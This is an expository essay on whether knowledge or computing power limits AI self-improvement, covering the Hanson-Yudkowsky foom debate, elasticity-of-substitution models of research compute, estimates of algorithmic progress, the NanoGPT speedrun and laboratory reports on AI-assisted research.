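Lenat and colleagues saw that when a program compiles its knowledge into a sequence of actions, the sequence runs faster but is harder to interpret, interrupt and modify. They recommended keeping a readable version as well, because the program sometimes needs access to the knowledge more than it needs speed.

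A language model can likewise use new information either by reading notes or by changing its parameters. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own training material from a short passage and then train on it. The model could afterwards answer 47.0 per cent of questions about such passages without rereading them, compared with 32.7 per cent before. However, it forgot some earlier passages as it learned from later ones.

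Whether training a model on its notes takes less computation than having it read them for every task depends on how often the notes change. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 4.2 × 10¹³ operations to read 3,000 tokens of notes. Training it on a million tokens of examples that teach the same things takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁶, or 1,000 times as many. If the notes stay the same for 10,000 tasks, training saves computation. If somebody corrects them every 100 tasks, training uses ten times as much computation as reading them. Storing the processed notes between tasks reduces the computation needed to read them, so the notes must stay the same for more tasks before training saves any. The 1979 rule about compiling functions that run often and change rarely applies here almost unchanged.

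Notes are also easier to correct. If an agent has written down that a shop accepts returns for 90 days and the limit is really 30, a person can find the sentence and change it. If a model learned the same mistake in training, the error is spread over many parameters, and further training to remove it may affect other answers. An agent that follows written steps can also stop between them for approval, which a model that has learned to give the final answer at once cannot do.

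Readable knowledge is not always well understood, though. At three notes per task, ReasoningBank could write about 2,000 on WebArena's 684 tasks, and few people would read them all. A clear note can also have no effect on what the model does, so a reviewer has to remove it and run the task again to see its effect. This test is simple for separate notes, but for trained parameters it usually requires an earlier copy of the model, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of many things learned in the same round of training.

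## Whether knowledge or computing power limits self-improvement

The agents in the last section improved the software around a language model, while people supplied the model, the chips and the tests. A system that kept improving itself would eventually run short of knowledge or computing power. Suppose a laboratory stopped buying chips and left all its research to AI systems. If ability comes mainly from organisation, as Lenat and his co-authors thought in 1979, the systems could keep progressing on the same machines by finding better ways to arrange and use what they know. If it comes mainly from raw computation, progress would slow until more chips arrived. If the missing knowledge has to come from the world, progress would have to wait for experiments, except in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the results.

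The three cases are hard to keep apart in practice, because the main experiments in AI research are training runs, which use chips.

### The 2008 debate

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and, according to the overview *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, again in person in 2011. "Foom" was their word for a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky thought that a program able to redesign itself might go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or even hours. Hanson expected many projects to improve gradually and to share or trade what they had learned, as firms do.

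Yudkowsky's posts in his collected debate with Hanson and colleagues describe several ways for progress to speed up. One discovery can lead to another, and an insight can make many later discoveries easier. The strongest effect comes when a system improves the part of itself that makes improvements. EURISKO had done a little of this, but Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people cross a search space quickly.

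Hanson took a different lesson from Lenat's work. In *I Heart CYC*, a post of 1 December 2008, he found it plausible that researchers overrated architecture, the general design of a system, and that programs learned slowly because they knew so little. If so, a brilliant new architecture would not cause an explosion, since the system would still have to acquire its knowledge. Yudkowsky answered with links to his earlier essays. One compares a word in a program to a lever, which does nothing once it is detached from its machine.

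Hanson also expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc's database well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved him wrong about that, but the large amount of text they need supports his belief that content matters.

In *Is The City-ularity Near?*, Hanson cited an estimate that the land around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, and attributed most of this value to the way the city is organised. Somebody with a deep theory of cities could in principle create as much value elsewhere. Hanson doubted that such a theory exists, because a city works well when people get many details right, and he thought the same was true of minds. On this view, organisation can be very valuable and still improve slowly. The comparison is weaker on speed, because a new city takes decades to build and a program can test a change to its own code in minutes.

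### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked in economic terms how much more ability a system gains when it uses its current ability to obtain more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms.

Suppose each unit of improvement lets the system find *k* more units in the next round. If *k* is 0.5, an initial gain of one unit leads to a total gain of two (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If *k* is 0.9, the total is ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the total has no limit. A modest change in *k* can therefore make the difference between a useful improvement and an explosion. *k* may also fall as the system uses up the easy improvements.

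When he announced the report, Yudkowsky gave an example from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years. He thought this growth was better evidence of brain tissue becoming more useful, presumably through improved wiring, than of a rule for how intelligence increases with brain size. A larger brain needs more food, so natural selection favours one only if the benefit outweighs this disadvantage. If he is right, better organisation made extra brain tissue more valuable, and the two grew together. We cannot tell from fossils how much each contributed.

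### Ten times the effort on the same chips

Economists use a *production function*, a formula that gives the output from a set of inputs. Let K be the compute available for research and E the research effort, from people or AI systems, and set both to 1 at the start. With equal weights, a common formula for the output is

F = (½Kʳ + ½Eʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

The *elasticity of substitution*, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. If it is above 1, they are substitutes. At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K times E. The table gives the output when effort grows and compute stays at 1:

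| Research effort | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1.998 | 32 | 266 |

When σ is 0.5, ten times the effort raises output to 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or 1.8 times its original level, and no amount of effort can more than double it. By the same arithmetic, a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on waiting for experiments still takes 55 per cent of the original time if the thinking becomes ten times as fast. When σ is 2, ten times the effort raises output to (0.5 + 0.5√10)², or 4.3 times its original level, and output can grow without limit. In this case, researchers with more time to think can make do with fewer experiments by choosing them more carefully, much as a good heuristic reduces the need for search.

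Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put a formula of this kind into a model of self-improvement. Let A be the quality of a laboratory's algorithms. It improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Once AI systems can do everything a researcher does, better algorithms let the same chips run more of these systems, so research effort grows with A.

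If σ is above 1, growth becomes explosive when φ + λ is greater than 1, as it is with values of 0.5 and 0.8. If σ is below 1, fixed compute limits F, so growth becomes explosive only when φ alone is greater than 1. In that case, a constant number of human researchers would already be producing faster and faster growth, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. With φ at 0.5, research could still become up to twice as fast in the equal-weights example, but the growth rate would decline as the algorithms improved.

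### Two answers from the same data

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how laboratories respond to prices. If researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, a laboratory with σ at 2 will use four times as much compute per researcher, and one with σ at 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the laboratories used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, so compute and researchers appeared to be good substitutes.

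They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, which keep growing. They replaced the second input, the amount of compute, with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

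The same spending can support both conclusions. Suppose the price of compute halves while the largest models come to need ten times as much of it, so that an experiment of that size costs five times as much. Suppose also that laboratories begin spending a larger share of their research budget on compute. An economist who measures the price per operation would conclude that compute is replacing researchers, because it became cheaper and took a larger share. An economist who measures the price of a large experiment would conclude that laboratories could not do without such experiments, because they took a larger share even as they became more expensive.

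The data are too weak to show which of these readings is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used one unit for research for every three it used to train its models. The exact ratio would not matter if it had stayed the same, but they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, as it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

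The choice between the two versions depends partly on whether small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If researchers could learn as much from an experiment a tenth of the size, they could run ten times as many on the same chips, so knowing how to extrapolate would substitute for a much larger computer. In the example with σ at 0.5, ten times the effort and ten times the experiments would multiply output by ten, compared with 1.8 for ten times the effort alone.

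### Improvements that appear only at scale

The history of AI software provides some evidence on that point. Researchers measure *algorithmic efficiency* by how much training compute a model needs to reach a given level of performance. If last year's methods needed three times as much as this year's, efficiency tripled. A widely used estimate that efficiency grows about threefold a year in the main stage of training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates, from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for all stages of training together. Over five years, 1.5-fold annual growth compounds to about eightfold, and tenfold annual growth to 100,000-fold.

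Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gains. The 2024 estimate implied that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed or replaced one improvement at a time in a small modern network and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together they accounted for a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Adding other researchers' estimates for the inventions they had not tested brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of 290 unexplained.

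The gains from a better algorithm can depend on the scale at which it is used. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, networks that process text one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced them, can relate all the tokens in a passage to each other at once. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352.

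Another 3.7 came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers had followed a 2020 rule that favoured larger models. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. The new rule can be stated in a sentence, but the researchers had to train many models to find it. The earlier rule was wrong partly because the experiments behind it were too small.

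By this reckoning, total efficiency improved about 3,360-fold, and the two changes that depend on scale account for 88 per cent of the gain, measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues attributed only about 20 per cent to the transformer, though they noted that this might be too low. Gundlach and colleagues' figure is extrapolated from much smaller models, the largest of which had 29 million parameters. They did not study reasoning models or anything else invented after 2023.

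If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, a laboratory with a small, fixed computer would have gained little from a decade of new algorithms. They put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold for training runs of 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give over ten years. Such a laboratory might not have noticed how good the transformer was. The result also counts against Hanson's low opinion of architecture, because one change of architecture produced a larger gain than all the other improvements combined, given enough compute to use it.

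Cunningham and colleagues express the extreme case as a formula. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute. Capability is T multiplied by A or T, whichever is smaller. If T is fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more compute.

But they also suggest another explanation, that researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they expected their computers to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small computers. We cannot tell from the historical record how many such algorithms exist, since few people with large budgets were looking for them.

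### A contest on fixed hardware

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, comes close to testing what better methods can achieve without more computing power. Contestants try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, all using the same type and number of processors. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. Better methods can therefore achieve a great deal on fixed hardware, at least with a small model and a fixed target.

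METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the contest to compare people with AI agents. It put the human labour behind a 1 per cent improvement at about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's estimates. Most of that time went into ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up takes about 350 successive improvements of 1 per cent, which would have cost nearly $900,000 at that rate.

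METR then let six AI models work on an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 each. The models found some improvements cheaply, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that picks the apples it can reach and leaves the higher ones to people. If that comparison is accurate, more computation helps these agents less than better ideas would. The experiment used models from mid-2026 or earlier, and a more capable model might find harder improvements.

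### What the laboratories report

Laboratories now measure how much AI contributes to their own research. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic now writes code so quickly that human review has become the bottleneck. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the amount of code its engineers merge per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that Anthropic's 2025 models made better research decisions than its researchers half the time, and that Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

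A model that writes a large share of the code may still do only a small share of the research. If writing code took a third of an engineer's time and became eight times as fast, the whole job would be only about 1.4 times as fast. In the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic's staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI tools. METR (2026) also criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample and for the framing and lack of detail in its questions.

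OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026) reproduces a chart from an OpenAI report that shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. These figures suggest that the researchers find the tools valuable, but they do not show how much the tools speed up research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report from Georgetown University, warns that nearly all such evidence comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

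*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) separates two kinds of progress that these figures combine. An AI system can become cheaper to run on tasks it already does, or it can learn to do tasks that previously only people could do. Suppose 20 per cent of the time in a research project goes to tasks only people can do. Even if AI systems did everything else instantly, the project could go at most five times as fast. If they learned to do the tasks that take up half of that time, the limit would rise to ten times. The paper's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it covers only the limit set by human labour.

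### A threshold for self-sustaining progress

Cunningham and colleagues used the available figures to estimate whether AI progress could speed up without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. Their calculation follows one turn of the loop:

1. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both grown about threefold a year, so 1 per cent more effort eventually brings about 1 per cent more efficiency.
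2. A model trained with 1 per cent more efficiency scores about 0.065 points higher on the index.
3. To keep up the acceleration, those 0.065 points must increase research effort by more than 1 per cent. That works out at about 15 per cent per point.

Recent productivity gains fall short of this threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025 that had no clear effect on productivity. If Anthropic's staff really have become four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. They would have had to become about 12 times as productive over those 16 points to reach the threshold.

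That result depends heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grew tenfold a year and research effort still grew only threefold, a productivity gain of 3.2 times would be enough, and the staff's own estimate would be above the threshold. If efficiency grew 2.5-fold, the staff would need to be about 19 times as productive. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, as OpenAI's coding figures suggest, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. They also expect each new point on the index to add more to research than earlier points did, so models could reach the threshold soon even if today's are below it.

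Passing the threshold would not guarantee an explosion, because the loop can weaken as it runs. AI systems may speed up only the parts of training that are easy to test. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI systems may also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues call this a *narrow* acceleration and consider it more likely in the near term than a broad one. In their model, broad abilities can fall behind because they need data that better algorithms do not supply.

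The supply of compute also grows. A laboratory with better models can earn or raise more money and buy more chips, and the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. A shortage of chips could therefore prevent an intelligence explosion from happening within weeks but still allow rapid progress over several years.

To learn more about the trade-off cheaply, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers may not help much, because few managers could tell the possible outcomes apart. In the formula with equal weights, doubling the researchers without adding compute multiplies output by 1.33 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.46 if σ is 2. With ten times as many researchers, the difference is obvious, since output is multiplied by 1.8 or 4.3. A laboratory could test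 this directly by giving randomly chosen teams ten times as much AI labour and no extra compute for experiments.
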